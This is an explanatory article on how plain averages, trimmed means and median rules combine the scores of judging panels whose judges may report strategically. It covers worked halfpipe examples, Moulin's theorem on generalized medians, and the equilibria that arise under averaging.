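# Trimmed Mean, Median and Plain Average in Panel Scoring with Strategic Judges

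## Scoring panels and three ways of combining scores

A scoring panel is a group of judges who each score the same performance, together with a rule that combines their scores into one final score. Sports federations rank figure skaters, divers and ski jumpers this way, and research funders, wine competitions and song contests also use panels. Economists who study panels mostly compare three rules. The plain average divides the sum of the scores by the number of judges. The trimmed mean drops some of the highest and lowest scores and averages the rest. The median is the middle score. If every judge scores honestly, choosing among the rules is a statistical question. But a judge who wants a particular result may report whatever score brings the final score closest to it, and that score depends on the rule.

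Freeski halfpipe, an Olympic event in which skiers perform tricks down a long channel of snow, has used first the plain average and then the trimmed mean. Each judge gives a run a whole number from 0 to 100. Until the 2018/19 season, five judges scored each run and the final score was their average. Since then there have been six judges, occasionally seven, and the highest and lowest scores are dropped before averaging. *Trimming of extreme votes and favoritism* (Krumer, Otto and Pawlowski, 2026) reproduces score sheets from both periods. Under the old rule, a run with scores of 88, 87, 86, 86 and 87 received 86.80. Under the new rule, six judges gave a poor run 60, 58, 56, 53, 60 and 42. Dropping the 42 and one of the two 60s, chosen at random, left a final score of 56.75. The plain average of all six scores is 54.83, and the median is 57.

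### Ideal scores and reports

The standard model puts all scores on a scale from 0 to 1, so a 60 in the halfpipe becomes .60. Each of the n judges has an ideal score p, which is the final score that judge would most like to see (economists also call it the judge's peak). Each judge submits a report s, which is sincere if it equals p. The ideal score can differ from the judge's honest assessment of what the performance deserves, since a biased judge may want a favourite to score higher.

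The model needs to assume that judges have single-peaked preferences, meaning that a judge likes the final score less the further it moves from the judge's ideal score in either direction. A judge whose ideal score is .25 prefers .30 to .40 and .20 to .10. The assumption doesn't determine how a judge compares scores on opposite sides of the ideal, so two judges who share the ideal score .25 may disagree on whether .15 is better than .40. The idea goes back to the economist Duncan Black in 1948, and Elkind, Lackner and Peters (2022), in *Preference Restrictions in Computational Social Choice*, consider it natural when people vote on the value of a numerical quantity, as judges on a panel do.

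Krumer and colleagues are less comfortable with this assumption because, they argue, most real preferences have more than one dimension. The assumption is mild for a judge who wants a particular skier to score about .90. But the model fits badly when a judge cares only that the skier beats a certain rival, because that judge is indifferent among all the winning scores.

### One family of rules

The three rules are settings of a single formula. Put the reports in order from lowest to highest and call them s(1), s(2), and so on up to s(n). Choose a trimming degree t, the number of reports to drop at each end. Then

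final score = (s(t+1) + s(t+2) + … + s(n−t)) / (n − 2t).

When t = 0, the formula drops no reports and gives the plain average. When t = 1, it drops the single highest and single lowest reports. The result is usually called the Olympic mean, and the newer halfpipe sheet uses it. With the largest possible t, an odd panel has one report left, the median, and an even panel has two, which the formula averages. A panel of five can use only t = 0, 1 or 2, which give the plain average, the Olympic mean and the median.

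Louis, Núñez and Xefteris (2019), in *Trimming extreme opinions in preference aggregation*, illustrate the differences with a panel of five whose ideal scores are .05, .15, .25, .65 and .85. Call them Judges 1 to 5, from lowest to highest. If all five report sincerely, the results are these:

| Rule | t | Reports that count | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 0 | .05, .15, .25, .65, .85 | 1.95 / 5 = .39 |
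| Olympic mean | 1 | .15, .25, .65 | 1.05 / 3 = .35 |
| Median | 2 | .25 | .25 |

Here each step of trimming brings the score closer to the median, but this does not always happen with sincere reports. A second panel from the same work has ideal scores of 0, 0, .30, .36 and 1. Its plain average is .332, its Olympic mean is .22, and its median is .30. Dropping the 1 lowers the average a lot, while dropping one 0 raises it only a little because another 0 remains.

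In February 1907 the British scientist Francis Galton wrote a letter to *Nature*, titled "One Vote, One Value", about juries that assess damages and committees that settle on a sum of money. He argued that every member should have the same authority, and complained that the average "gives a voting power to 'cranks' in proportion to their crankiness", as Karl Pearson quotes him in the chapter *Statistical Investigations* of the biography *Life and Letters of Francis Galton*. Galton preferred the median because a majority finds any other figure either too high or too low. In the panel of five, three judges want less than the average of .39, and the same three want less than the trimmed mean of .35. Two judges want less than the median of .25, and two want more.

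Galton's cranks may honestly hold odd opinions, but a strategic judge can do the same damage deliberately by choosing how extreme a score to give.

### The statistical case for trimming

Statisticians also distrust the average for reasons unrelated to strategy. Suppose that a performance has some true worth, and that every judge tries to report it but misses by a random amount. If four judges report .28, .29, .30 and .31, and a fifth types .90 by mistake, the average is .416, while the Olympic mean and the median are both .30.

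How much to trim depends on how common very large errors are. If errors follow the normal distribution, or bell curve, the average is the best estimate. With heavier tails, where very large errors are more common, the average can be useless. NIST, the US standards institute, shows this with 10,000 random numbers from the Cauchy distribution, which is symmetric around zero and has extremely heavy tails. Their average was 3.70 and their median was −0.016. On careful observations, however, the median has a larger probable error than the average, as Pearson also notes.

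The trimmed mean is a compromise between the average and the median. In *Descriptive Statistics for Nonparametric Models II. Location*, Bickel and Lehmann compared three broad classes of estimators and found that only trimmed means and certain close relatives both resist outliers and stay highly efficient relative to the average, whatever distribution the data come from.

*Finite-sample properties of the trimmed mean* (Oliveira, Orenstein and Rico, 2025) proves an even stronger result for data that someone has tampered with. An adversary may replace a certain fraction of the observations, always less than half, with any values. The trimmed mean drops from each end as many observations as the adversary could have replaced, plus a few more, whose number depends on the desired confidence. Its error is then, up to a constant factor, as small as any estimator can guarantee. The theorem applies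 to samples much larger than a judging panel, since at 95 per cent confidence the extra observations come to five at each end, and a halfpipe panel has only six judges. For small panels, the case for trimming rests on examples like the mistyped .90 and on practical experience.

### Two meanings of "private preferences"

Judges' reports differ partly because of random error and partly because the judges want different things. The literature calls the second cause "private preferences", a phrase with two meanings that are easy to confuse.

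A preference can be private in the sense that it is personal and the judge has a stake in the result. Krumer and colleagues use "private" this way to describe a judge's inner wish to see a favourite do well, which they contrast with the judge's concern for reputation. Their example is a judge scoring a skier from the same country.

In the other sense, a preference is private when the other judges do not know it. A stake can be personal without being hidden. Halfpipe score sheets show the skier's nation and the officials' records identify the judges, so everyone can see who is scoring a compatriot, though not how much the judge cares. Louis and colleagues went further in their laboratory experiment and showed all five members of a group one another's ideal scores. Conversely, a judge with no favourite may have noticed a fault that the others missed, and that knowledge is hidden until the judge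 reveals it.

A third phrase, "private values", adds to the confusion. It means that a judge's ideal score depends only on what that judge knows. Gershkov, Kleiner and colleagues (2023), in *Voting with interdependent values*, separate the cases with one formula. Each voter receives a signal, a piece of information about the decision, and

ideal score = γ × (own signal) + (1 − γ) × (average of the others' signals),

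where the weight γ (gamma) lies between 1/n and 1. Take a panel of five in which one judge's signal is .80 and the other four average .40. If γ = 1, values are private and the judge's ideal score is .80, whatever the others have seen. If γ = .6, the ideal score is .64, and the judge would want to revise it on learning more about the others' signals. If γ = 1/5, it is .48, the average of all five signals, and every judge on the panel has that same ideal score. Economists call this last case common values. In all three cases the signals may be hidden. Whether judges know one another's signals and whether they would care about them are separate questions.

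### When reports respond to the rule

The statistical argument for trimming assumes that the reports don't depend on how they will be combined. This is true of thermometer readings, which stay the same whether the scientist plans to take their average or their median. Louis and colleagues point out that judges with a stake in the outcome may choose their scores based on how the panel will combine them.

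For example, suppose Judge 4, whose ideal score is .65, reports 1 while the other four judges report sincerely. The plain average rises from .39 to .46, closer to Judge 4's ideal. The Olympic mean drops the 1 as the highest report but still rises, from .35 to .417, because Judge 5's .85 is no longer the highest and now counts. The median does not change. It is strategy-proof, meaning that no judge can gain by reporting insincerely, whatever the others report.

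The theorem about tampered data covers dishonest judges only when they are a minority of the panel and the remaining scores are independent draws around one true value. On this panel, all five judges want different scores and are free to exaggerate. Even a shared goal does not guarantee sincerity. In a 1996 article, David Austen-Smith and Jeffrey Banks showed that jurors who all want the correct verdict can still have reason to vote against their own opinion of the case.

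A trimmed mean can remove a biased score after the judge has written it down, which is what the statistical results concern. It may also change the score the judge writes. Evidence for the first effect is not evidence for the second, and predicting the second requires working out which scores the judges would settle on.

Game theory has two concepts that matter for panels. The first is Nash equilibrium, a set of reports from which no single judge gains by changing his or her own. Suppose the same five judges use the Olympic mean and all report .60. Any judge who moves alone becomes the highest or the lowest, the rule drops that report, and the final score stays at .60. This is a Nash equilibrium, although three of the five judges would like a score of .25 or less. Louis and colleagues conclude that any final score can arise in a Nash equilibrium once a rule trims at all, which makes the concept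 almost useless for predicting scores under such rules.

A strong equilibrium, which Robert Aumann introduced in 1959, is a set of reports from which no group of judges can jointly move so that every member gains. The unanimous .60 is not a strong equilibrium. If Judges 1 and 2 both switch to .05, the rule drops one .05 and one .60, the score falls to .417, and both are better off. Reports of 0, 0, 0, 1 and 1 are a strong equilibrium, with an Olympic mean of .33. Judges 1, 2 and 3 want a lower score but are already at the bottom of the scale, and Judges 4 and 5 want a higher one but are already at the top. A group with members from both sides could not agree on which way to move the score.

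## Why the median rewards sincere reports

Under the Olympic mean, the five judges must work out which side of the final score each of them will be on to arrive at reports of 0, 0, 0, 1 and 1. Under the median, a judge doesn't need to predict this, because with an odd panel and single-peaked preferences, a sincere report is at least as good as any other, whatever the other judges report.

For any judge on a panel of five, the other four reports have two middle values, L and H, with L the lower. If the judge's own report s is below L, the median of all five is L. If s is above H, the median is H. If s lies between them, the median is s. So the judge can bring about any final score from L to H, but none outside that range.

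A judge whose ideal score lies between L and H gets exactly that score by reporting it. A judge whose ideal score is above H gets H by reporting sincerely. Any other score they could bring about is lower, which is worse for a judge with single-peaked preferences. Likewise, a judge whose ideal score is below L gets L by reporting sincerely, and any other score they could bring about is higher. The argument works for any odd n, because the other n − 1 judges are then even in number and have two middle reports, L and H.

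On the panel with ideal scores .05, .15, .25, .65 and .85, the other four judges' reports are .05, .15, .25 and .85 when Judge 4 chooses a report, so L is .15 and H is .25. If Judge 4 reports .65, the median is .25, and any other report from .25 to 1 gives the same result. A report below .25 lowers the median, which moves it further from Judge 4's ideal score.

The proof doesn't depend on what the judge believes about the others. Jennings, Laraki and colleagues (2021) point out in *New Characterizations of Strategy-Proofness under Single-Peakedness* that under a strategy-proof rule, sincerity is the best strategy even for people whose beliefs are wrong. It also doesn't matter how a judge compares scores on opposite sides of the ideal, because when the judge can't get the ideal score, all the scores they can get lie on the same side of it. But a sincere report may not be fair, because a judge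 who wants the highest possible score for a favourite has an ideal score of 1 and sincerely reports 1.

Groups of judges cannot gain by misreporting together either. If all five judges report sincerely and the median is .25, a group that wants a lower score can include only judges whose ideal scores are below .25. The judges at .25 or above are a majority of the panel and are all outside the group, so the median cannot fall below .25 whatever the group reports. More generally, Weymark (2011) explains in *A unified approach to strategy-proofness for single-peaked preferences* that when all single-peaked preferences are possible, any rule that is strategy-proof for individuals is also strategy-proof for groups.

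Duncan Black had arrived at the median in 1948 through majority voting. In a vote between .25 and any lower score, the judge at .25 and the two judges above prefer .25, and if the alternative is higher, the judge at .25 and the two below prefer .25. No other score can beat the median of an odd panel, which makes precise Galton's complaint that a majority finds any other figure too high or too low.

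### Phantom votes and Moulin's theorem

Other rules share this property. If the final score is the lowest report, a judge can lower the score but can't raise it above the lowest of the other reports. A sincere report then brings the final score as close as possible to the one the judge thinks is right. Elkind and colleagues note that the same is true of the second lowest report, the third lowest, or any other fixed position in the order.

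The economist Hervé Moulin found all the rules of this kind. Moulin (1980), in *On strategy-proofness and single peakedness*, considered rules that use only the judges' ideal scores and that are both anonymous and efficient. Under an anonymous rule, it makes no difference which judge submitted which score. Under an efficient rule, the panel never ends up with one score when every judge would prefer another, which with single-peaked preferences means that the final score lies between the lowest and the highest ideal scores. Moulin proved that such a rule is strategy-proof if and only if it has the form

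final score = median of s₁, …, sₙ, k₁, …, kₙ₋₁,

where the k's are fixed numbers on the scale that the organisers choose before anyone reports. Economists call them phantom votes, as if n − 1 extra judges sat on the panel and always gave the same scores. A rule of this form is a generalized median rule.

A panel of five has four phantom votes. On the panel used so far, different choices of the four give quite different results:

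| Phantom votes | Final score | The rule in words |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 1, 1 | .25 | the ordinary median |
| 0, 0, 0, 0 | .05 | the lowest report |
| 0, 0, 0, 1 | .15 | the second lowest report |
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | .85 | the highest report |
| .50, .50, .50, .50 | .50 | .50, unless all five reports lie on the same side of it |

Every such rule is strategy-proof. For any one judge, the other n − 1 reports and the n − 1 phantom votes are 2n − 2 numbers that the judge can't change. Since 2n − 2 is even, there are again two middle numbers, L and H, and the earlier proof applies unchanged.

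The harder half of the theorem is that no other rules qualify. This outline of the argument follows Jennings and colleagues. Under a strategy-proof rule, a judge who reports less than the final score cannot lower that score by changing the report. Otherwise, some judge whose ideal score equals that report would want to change it, even if the new final score fell below the ideal, because single-peaked preferences leave open how a judge compares scores on either side of the ideal. A lower report can't raise the final score either. So the organisers could replace every report below the final score with 0, and every report above it with 1, without changing the final score.

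Let k(j) be the final score when j judges report 1 and all the others report 0. Suppose that the final score x is not one of the reports, and that j judges reported more than x. After the replacement, j judges report 1 and the rest report 0, so x must equal k(j). If x is one of the reports, a similar argument shows that it lies between two of these k values. Either way, of the n reports and the numbers k(1) to k(n − 1), at most n − 1 lie below x and at most n − 1 lie above it. There are 2n − 1 numbers in total, so x is their median. We can leave out k(0) and k(n) because efficiency requires the score to be 0 if every judge wants 0, and 1 if every judge wants 1.

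Without the efficiency condition, there are n + 1 phantom votes, which can outvote even a unanimous panel. If a panel of five has six phantoms at .50, the final score is always .50. No judge can gain by misreporting under that rule, but only because no judge can affect the score.

Moulin assumed that the rule uses only the judges' ideal scores. Weymark showed that this assumption is unnecessary for efficient rules, because any efficient and strategy-proof rule ignores everything else about the judges' preferences. If a federation with an efficient rule also asked its judges how strongly they felt, or how they would rank .40 against .10, it could not use the answers without giving some judge a reason to lie.

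The theorem leaves a large family to choose from, and two later results support rules near the ordinary median. Jennings and colleagues considered what happens when everyone stretches or squeezes the scale in the same way, for example by marking all middling performances more generously. Among anonymous, strategy-proof rules, only those that pick a fixed position in the order of reports (or ignore the reports entirely) always produce a final score that moves with the scale. A phantom vote at .50, by contrast, stays there even when the judges' score for an average performance moves to .65. Nakada and Yoshimura (2026), in *Peak-Robust Voting Rules*, do not consider strategy. They require that the chosen score never lose a majority vote to a rejected one, whatever single-peaked preferences lie behind the ideal scores, and that changes in the most extreme ideal scores not affect the result. The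 median is the only efficient rule that meets both requirements.

### Why averaging does not qualify

The plain average and the trimmed mean are anonymous, and with sincere reports they always give a score between the lowest and highest ideals. So if either rule were strategy-proof, it would have to be a generalized median rule whose phantom votes are the numbers k(1) to k(4) from the proof, which are easy to compute.

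For the plain average of five reports, k(j) is j/5, so the phantoms would be .20, .40, .60 and .80. The median of these four numbers and the five sincere reports is .40, but the plain average of the reports is .39. For the Olympic mean, one report of 1 and four reports of 0 give 0, two reports of 1 give 1/3, three give 2/3, and four give 1. The median of those four numbers and the five reports is .333, but the Olympic mean of the reports is .35. No other phantoms are possible, so neither rule is strategy-proof. (The figures .40 and .333 are the scores that strategic judges reach under the two rules.)

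Judge 4 gains by reporting 1 instead of .65, and the same opportunity exists under any trimmed mean that averages several reports. Unless those reports are all equal, the highest of them is above the final score, and the judge who gave it would usually like the final score to be higher. Raising that report raises the score, because either the report still counts and is now larger, or it is dropped and a larger one takes its place. The exception is when one of the dropped reports has the same value, so that an equal report takes its place. When only one report remains, it is the final score, so the judge who gave it has nothing to gain by changing it.

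### Panels with an even number of judges

Panels with an even number of judges usually average the two middle reports, and this can let a judge gain by reporting insincerely. Suppose four judges have ideal scores of .20, .40, .60 and .80. If all report sincerely, the final score is .50, the average of .40 and .60. If the judge at .40 reports .20 instead, the middle reports are .20 and .60, and the final score is .40, that judge's ideal.

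The judge at .60 has the same opportunity in the other direction. If both judges take it, the reports are .20, .20, .80 and .80, and the final score is .50 again. Sincere reports would have given the same score, but the score sheet now shows two sharply opposed camps instead of the actual spread of opinion.

Halfpipe panels usually have six judges, so this problem can arise in practice. On the sheet with scores of 60, 58, 56, 53, 60 and 42, the median is 57, halfway between 56 and 58. If the federation used the median and the judge who gave 56 wanted that to be the final score, the judge could have achieved it by reporting 54.

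One repair, which Black assumed, is to give one member of an even panel the power to break ties. Another, which treats all judges alike, is always to take the lower of the two middle reports, or always the higher. Both rules are strategy-proof because they pick a fixed position in the order, but taking the lower report systematically favours harsh judges and taking the higher favours generous ones. A third repair keeps the balance by placing one phantom vote in the middle of the scale. With four judges and phantoms at 0, .50 and 1, the example again gives .50, and it still does if the judge at .40 reports .20. The drawback is that the organisers' choice of .50 decides the result whenever the two middle reports lie on opposite sides of it.

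### Equilibria that nobody wants

Under the median, a sincere report is never worse than another report, but it is often no better, because a judge can usually submit many different scores without affecting the result. This allows strange equilibria like the unanimous .60 under the Olympic mean. If the same five judges all report .95, none of them can shift the median alone, so the panel is in a Nash equilibrium even though no judge wants a score above .85.

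Adjusting the phantom votes does not help. Suppose every judge reports k, the value of one of the phantoms. If one judge then changes their report, the other n − 1 reports and the phantom still equal k. These are n of the 2n − 1 numbers, a majority, so the final score is still k, even if all the judges would prefer the same other score.

Saijo, Sjöström and Yamato (2007) regard this as a general weakness of strategy-proof rules, many of which have several Nash equilibria, some with the wrong outcome. Their other theoretical objection is that a false report, like the truth, may never do worse than any other report, so people can choose sensibly and still produce a bad result. That objection does not apply to the median of an odd panel with at least three judges. For any insincere report, the other judges' scores could be such that both that report and the judge's ideal score lie between L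 and H, and sincerity is then strictly better. According to *Secure Implementation Experiments*, only some strategy-proof mechanisms avoid the unwanted equilibria. One is the Groves mechanism with single-peaked preferences, but it relies on payments between participants and so is of little use to a judging panel.

A sports federation probably need not worry much about five judges stuck at .95. Each would have to submit a score that he or she considers too high, when a sincere report could not hurt and might help. If any three of them report sincerely instead, the final score falls to .85 or lower and all three gain, so the unanimous .95 is not a strong equilibrium. Louis and colleagues show that the median has many strong equilibria, but all of them give the same final score, the ideal score of the median judge.

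### A judge has to see that sincerity is best

A rule may be strategy-proof without the judges realising it, and auctions show that this matters. In a second-price auction, the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid, so the best sealed bid is what the item is worth to the bidder. An auctioneer can get the same result by raising the price on a clock until only one bidder remains, and the best strategy is to stay in until the price reaches that value. Experiments have found that people understand the clock version more easily.

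The economist Shengwu Li proposed obvious strategy-proofness in 2015 to capture the difference. Sincerity is obviously best if, whenever a participant has to choose, the worst result that could follow from the sincere choice is at least as good as the best result that could follow from any other. The participant can then see that sincerity is best without working out what others might do.

*Gibbard-Satterthwaite Success Stories and Obvious Strategyproofness* (Bade and Gonczarowski, 2016) proves that the median fails the test of obvious strategyproofness with three or more judges. Suppose a judge on a panel of five has an ideal score of .25. If the judge reports .25, the worst case is a final score of 1, which happens when the other four all report 1. If the judge reports .60, the best case is a final score of .25, which happens when the other four all report .25. Judged this way, .60 looks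 like the better report. The comparison is unfair because it assumes different reports from the other judges in each case, but a judge who does not hold those reports fixed may reason like this.

Asking the judges to speak in turn doesn't solve the problem, because the first to speak faces the same comparison. Bade and Gonczarowski show which rules do pass. One is the lowest report, if the panel finds it by counting up from the bottom of the scale until a judge says stop. A judge who waits for his or her ideal score can only end up between the current number and that ideal, which is at least as good as stopping now. The highest report also passes if the panel counts down from the top. The general form, apart from a minor variation, is a "dictatorship with safeguards against extremism". One judge can choose any score in a central range but needs the consent of certain colleagues to go outside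 it, and more of them must agree as the score becomes more extreme.

None of these would make a good scoring panel, since one harsh, generous or privileged judge would settle most results. A rule can also fail the test without confusing many people. Bade and Gonczarowski show that majority voting between two options fails it, yet few voters have trouble deciding which of two options to support. Still, Saijo and colleagues cite experiments on second-price auctions and on another strategy-proof mechanism in which very few subjects revealed what the item was really worth to them. A federation that adopts the median would do well to explain the argument about L and H to its judges, because the rule may not produce sincere reports on its own.

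### When preferences are not single-peaked

The proof also depends on single-peaked preferences, an assumption that Krumer and colleagues doubted. The kind of judge they describe, who cares only that a skier beats a rival, is harmless here. If the rival has .80, any report above .80 does all this judge can do to help the skier win, but it reveals little about what the judge thinks of the run.

A judge who dislikes compromise is a bigger problem. Suppose a skier has performed a manoeuvre that was either brilliant or against the rules. One judge thinks it was probably brilliant and most wants a final score of .90. If the panel will not agree, this judge would rather see 0, and regards .50 as the worst score because it is wrong on either view. The other four judges report .10, .30, .50 and .60. If this judge sincerely reports .90, the final score is .50. Reporting 0 makes it .30, which this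 judge prefers. By the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, if at least three scores are attainable and judges may have any preferences, the only strategy-proof rule is to let one judge decide.

The remaining question is how easily a judge can exploit the opening. Yoshimura (2026), in *Safe manipulation of tops-only voting rules*, measures this by the number of other reports a voter must know in order to manipulate safely. A safe manipulation never gives a worse result than sincerity, whatever the unknown reports turn out to be, and sometimes gives a better one. For a generalized median rule, the smallest number of known reports that can make this possible is

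1 + the smaller of (phantom votes at the bottom of the scale, phantom votes at the top).

The ordinary median of five has two phantoms at each end, so a judge must know at least three colleagues' reports to misreport safely. If the judge in the example knows only that three colleagues reported .10, .30 and .50, a final score of .90 is out of reach whatever the fourth reports. A sincere report gives a final score between .30 and .50, and a report of 0 gives one between .10 and .30, so the judge can safely report 0. If the judge knew only about the .10 and the .30, the other two colleagues might both have reported 1. A sincere report would then have produced .90, and a report of 0 would have produced .30.

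With all four phantoms at .50, knowing that one colleague reported .40 is enough to give this judge a reason to misreport. The sincere report of .90 then guarantees a final score of .50, the result this judge likes least. A report of 0 can't do worse, and does better if everyone else reports below .50.

Under the median, a judge on an odd panel of n must know (n + 1)/2 of the other reports to misreport without risk, more than under any other generalized median rule. Yoshimura also proves that no rule can require more if it is anonymous, follows a unanimous panel, and never abandons a winning score because another judge switches to it. But on a different measure, based only on which preferences could ever give a judge a reason to misreport, the median is among the most manipulable rules of its family, since one judge's report never rules out any score. The two results are compatible because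 a judge with unusual preferences often has an opportunity to manipulate the median, but needs to know a lot to use it safely. On a panel of five, that means knowing what three of four colleagues will report, which is unlikely if they score in separate booths and quite possible if they discuss the run first.

Voters who know nothing about the others can still compare the range of results that each report leaves open. A manipulation is obvious if its best possible result is better than sincerity's best, or its worst is better than sincerity's worst. (Li's similarly named test instead compares the worst of one with the best of the other.) Arribillaga and Bonifacio (2022), in *Obvious manipulations of tops-only voting rules*, show that a generalized median rule is free of obvious manipulations exactly when its lowest phantom is at the bottom of the scale or one step above it, and its highest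 is at the top or one step below. On the halfpipe scale, that means 0 or 1 and 99 or 100. The ordinary median passes this test. A rule with phantoms at 20, 40, 60 and 80 fails it, but only a judge with very odd preferences, such as liking 10 best and 15 least, could take advantage. By reporting 50, this judge makes any score below 20 impossible, including 15.

*Obvious group manipulations in voting* (Arribillaga, Bonifacio and Fioravanti, 2026) extends the idea of an obvious manipulation to judges who coordinate their reports without knowing how the others will vote. Its results imply that under the median of five no pair of judges has an obvious manipulation, but some groups of three do. For example, three judges may have favourite scores of 10, 50 and 90 and all prefer 70 to 30. If they report sincerely, the final score could be 30, but if all three report 70, it is certain to be 70. A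 judge with single-peaked preferences and a favourite score of 10 would never join such a group, because 30 is closer to 10 than 70 is.

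## How the plain average invites exaggeration

Almost all judges with single-peaked preferences have a reason to misreport under the plain average, whereas none do under the median of an odd panel. *Collective intelligence through aggregation* (2026) points out that a judge who finds the average too high can pull it down by reporting a score lower than their true opinion. A judge who finds it too low can push it up by reporting a higher one. The plain average is nevertheless the usual way to combine paper reviews, student evaluations of teaching and many expert judgments, so it matters how much judges would exaggerate.

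### The best report for one judge

Let T be the total of n − 1 judges' reports. If the remaining judge reports s, the final score is (T + s)/n. As s goes from 0 to 1, the final score goes from T/n to (T + 1)/n. The judge can therefore choose any final score in an interval of width 1/n, whose position depends on the other reports.

With single-peaked preferences, the best point in the window is the ideal score p if the window contains it, and otherwise the end nearest to p. Solving (T + s)/n = p for s gives the rule that the economists Renault and Trannoy (2003), in *Protecting Minorities through the Average Voting Rule*, state for voters with any weights. For a panel with equal weights it becomes

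best report = np − T, or 0 if np − T is negative, or 1 if np − T is more than 1.

On the panel with ideal scores .05, .15, .25, .65 and .85, if the others report sincerely, Judge 4 faces a total of 1.30 and can bring about any final score from .26 to .46. Reaching the ideal of .65 would take a report of np − T = 1.95, so the best report is 1. Judge 3, also facing sincere reports, has a total of 1.70 and can bring about any final score from .34 to .54. Reaching the ideal of .25 would take a report of −.45, so the best report is 0. A judge with an ideal score of .40 who faced the same total would do best to report .30, which brings the average to exactly .40.

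Judges need little information to apply this rule. Judge 4 should report 1 whenever the other four reports average .5625 or less, whatever the individual reports are. On a panel of 100 the window is only .01 wide, so a judge who can guess whether the final score will be above or below their ideal will nearly always know the best report.

A judge who stays sincere while others exaggerate loses influence. If Judges 4 and 5 both report 1 while Judges 1, 2 and 3 report sincerely, the final score rises from .39 to .49, even though those three are a majority of the panel and all wanted .25 or less.

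### When every judge does this

Suppose the reports form a Nash equilibrium and the final score is y. A judge whose ideal score is above y must report 1, because otherwise a slightly higher report would bring the score closer to the ideal. Likewise, a judge whose ideal score is below y must report 0. Only a judge whose ideal score is exactly y can report anything in between. So if all the ideal scores differ, at most one judge gives a score other than 0 or 1.

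*Pure Nash Equilibria under the Affine Mechanism* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proves this for unequal weights too, and for proposals with several dimensions. If a panel averages marks for technique and style separately, and each judge wants both averages close to his or her own targets, then technique and style are separate contests with the same pattern of reports.

On the running panel, the equilibrium reports are 0, 0, 0, 1 and 1, and the final score is .40. No judge's ideal score is .40, so no judge reports a score between 0 and 1. If Judge 3's ideal score were .45 instead of .25, the other four would still report 0, 0, 1 and 1, and Judge 3 could choose any final score from .40 to .60. Judge 3 would get .45 by reporting .25, and so would misreport despite being the only judge to get exactly his or her ideal score.

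With the original ideals, the judges misreport by .05, .15, .25, .35 and .15, or .19 on average. Yet the final score moves only from .39 to .40, because Judges 1 to 3 take .45 off the total, Judges 4 and 5 add .50, and the difference of .05 divided by five is .01. The individual scores are much more misleading than the final score, since three judges appear to think the performance worthless and two perfect, although none of the five holds either view.

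Judges 1 to 3 are slightly worse off than if everyone had been sincere, but each would be even worse off returning to a sincere report alone. If Judge 3 reported .25 again while the others kept their extreme reports, the final score would rise to .45.

Exaggeration does not always cancel out. Suppose two judges want .10 and three want .40, so the sincere average is .28. The two harsh judges can lower their reports by only .10 each before they reach the bottom of the scale, while the other three can raise theirs by .60 each. In equilibrium the harsh judges report 0, the other three reports add up to 2, and the final score is .40. Since these three judges share an ideal score, they can divide the 2 among themselves in many ways, such as 1, 1 and 0 or two thirds each, but every equilibrium gives the same final score.

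### Where the final score ends up

Renault and Trannoy found a formula for the final score that needs only the ideal scores and the size of the panel. With equal weights, the equilibrium score is

y = median of p₁, …, pₙ, 1/n, 2/n, …, (n − 1)/n.

When j of the n judges report 1 and the rest report 0, the average is j/n. On the running panel, these fractions are .20, .40, .60 and .80, which give the median of .40 found earlier.

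We can prove this by counting the numbers in the list above and below y. If j judges have ideal scores above y, they all report 1, so y is at least j/n and at most n − 1 − j of the fractions lie above y. Together with the j ideal scores, that makes at most n − 1 numbers above y. If m judges have ideal scores of y or more, the others all report 0, so y is at most m/n and at most m − 1 of the fractions lie below y. Together with the n − m ideal scores below y, that again makes at most n − 1 numbers. The list has 2n − 1 numbers, so y must be its median. A list has only one median, so every equilibrium gives the same final score.

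To find y quickly by hand, you can also count the judges from the highest ideal score to the lowest until the share of the panel counted is at least as large as the next ideal score. Then y is the smaller of that share and the last ideal score counted. On the running panel, the share after Judge 5 is .20, which is less than Judge 4's ideal score of .65, so the count continues. After Judge 4 the share is .40, which is more than Judge 3's .25, so the count stops and y is .40, the smaller of .40 and .65.

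The formula has the form of Moulin's generalized median rules, with the phantom votes spread evenly over the scale. The equilibrium score therefore always lies between the median ideal score and the middle of the scale, or equals one of them. On the running panel, the median rule gives .25, while exaggeration under the average gives .40, which is closer to the middle of the scale at .50. Whether this pull towards the middle is desirable depends partly on how much protection a minority of the panel should have.

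Organisers can limit exaggeration by narrowing the range of permitted reports, but this also changes the result. Renault and Trannoy show that if judges may report no more than c, and at least one judge's ideal score is c or lower, the fractions in the formula become c/n, 2c/n and so on. With a cap of .80, the running panel reports 0, 0, 0, .80 and .80, and the final score falls from .40 to .32. A cap also rules out any final score above it, so five judges who all want .90 would get .80.

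### How judges could get there

Li and colleagues show that judges move towards an equilibrium if they take turns revising their reports, each choosing the best reply to the others' current reports. A judge needs to see the others' reports, but doesn't need to know the ideal scores behind them or work out the equilibrium in advance.

Suppose the five judges all start at .60, which is a Nash equilibrium under the Olympic mean. Under the plain average it unravels:

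| Judge who moves | Ideal score | New report | Final score after the move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | .05 | 0 | .48 |
| Judge 2 | .15 | 0 | .36 |
| Judge 3 | .25 | .05 | .25 |
| Judge 4 | .65 | 1 | .33 |
| Judge 5 | .85 | 1 | .41 |
| Judge 3 again | .25 | 0 | .40 |

Judge 3 briefly gets the ideal score of .25 with a moderate-looking report, but has to lower that report to 0 when Judges 4 and 5 respond. After that, no judge wants to change their report.

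The process settles down because a single quantity falls with every improving move. Li and colleagues assume that judges want to minimise the squared distance between the final score and their ideal. For a panel with equal weights, the quantity is

y² − (2/n) × (p₁s₁ + p₂s₂ + … + pₙsₙ).

When one judge changes a report, this quantity changes by exactly as much as that judge's squared distance does. Judge 1's move in the table cuts that judge's squared distance from .3025 to .1849, and the quantity falls by the same .1176. Its lowest possible value on this panel is −.44, reached when the reports are 0, 0, 0, 1 and 1. Game theorists call a game with such a quantity a potential game.

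Real judges rarely get to revise their scores in this way, since most panels score a performance only once. They might learn to exaggerate over a season, but their ideal scores change with each performance, so the process at best describes a panel's habits.

### Why groups cannot do better

Nash equilibrium is a poor predictor of the result under the trimmed mean and the median because it allows outcomes such as the unanimous .60 or .95. The plain average has no such equilibria because every report affects the result. Its equilibria are also strong equilibria, which is a stricter condition.

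The reasoning is the same as for reports of 0, 0, 0, 1 and 1 under the Olympic mean. Judges whose ideal score is below the final score y already report 0, and those whose ideal is above it already report 1. Neither group can move the score further in the direction it wants, and the two groups want opposite changes. A judge whose ideal score is exactly y would be worse off with any change. Every Nash equilibrium under the average is therefore a strong equilibrium.

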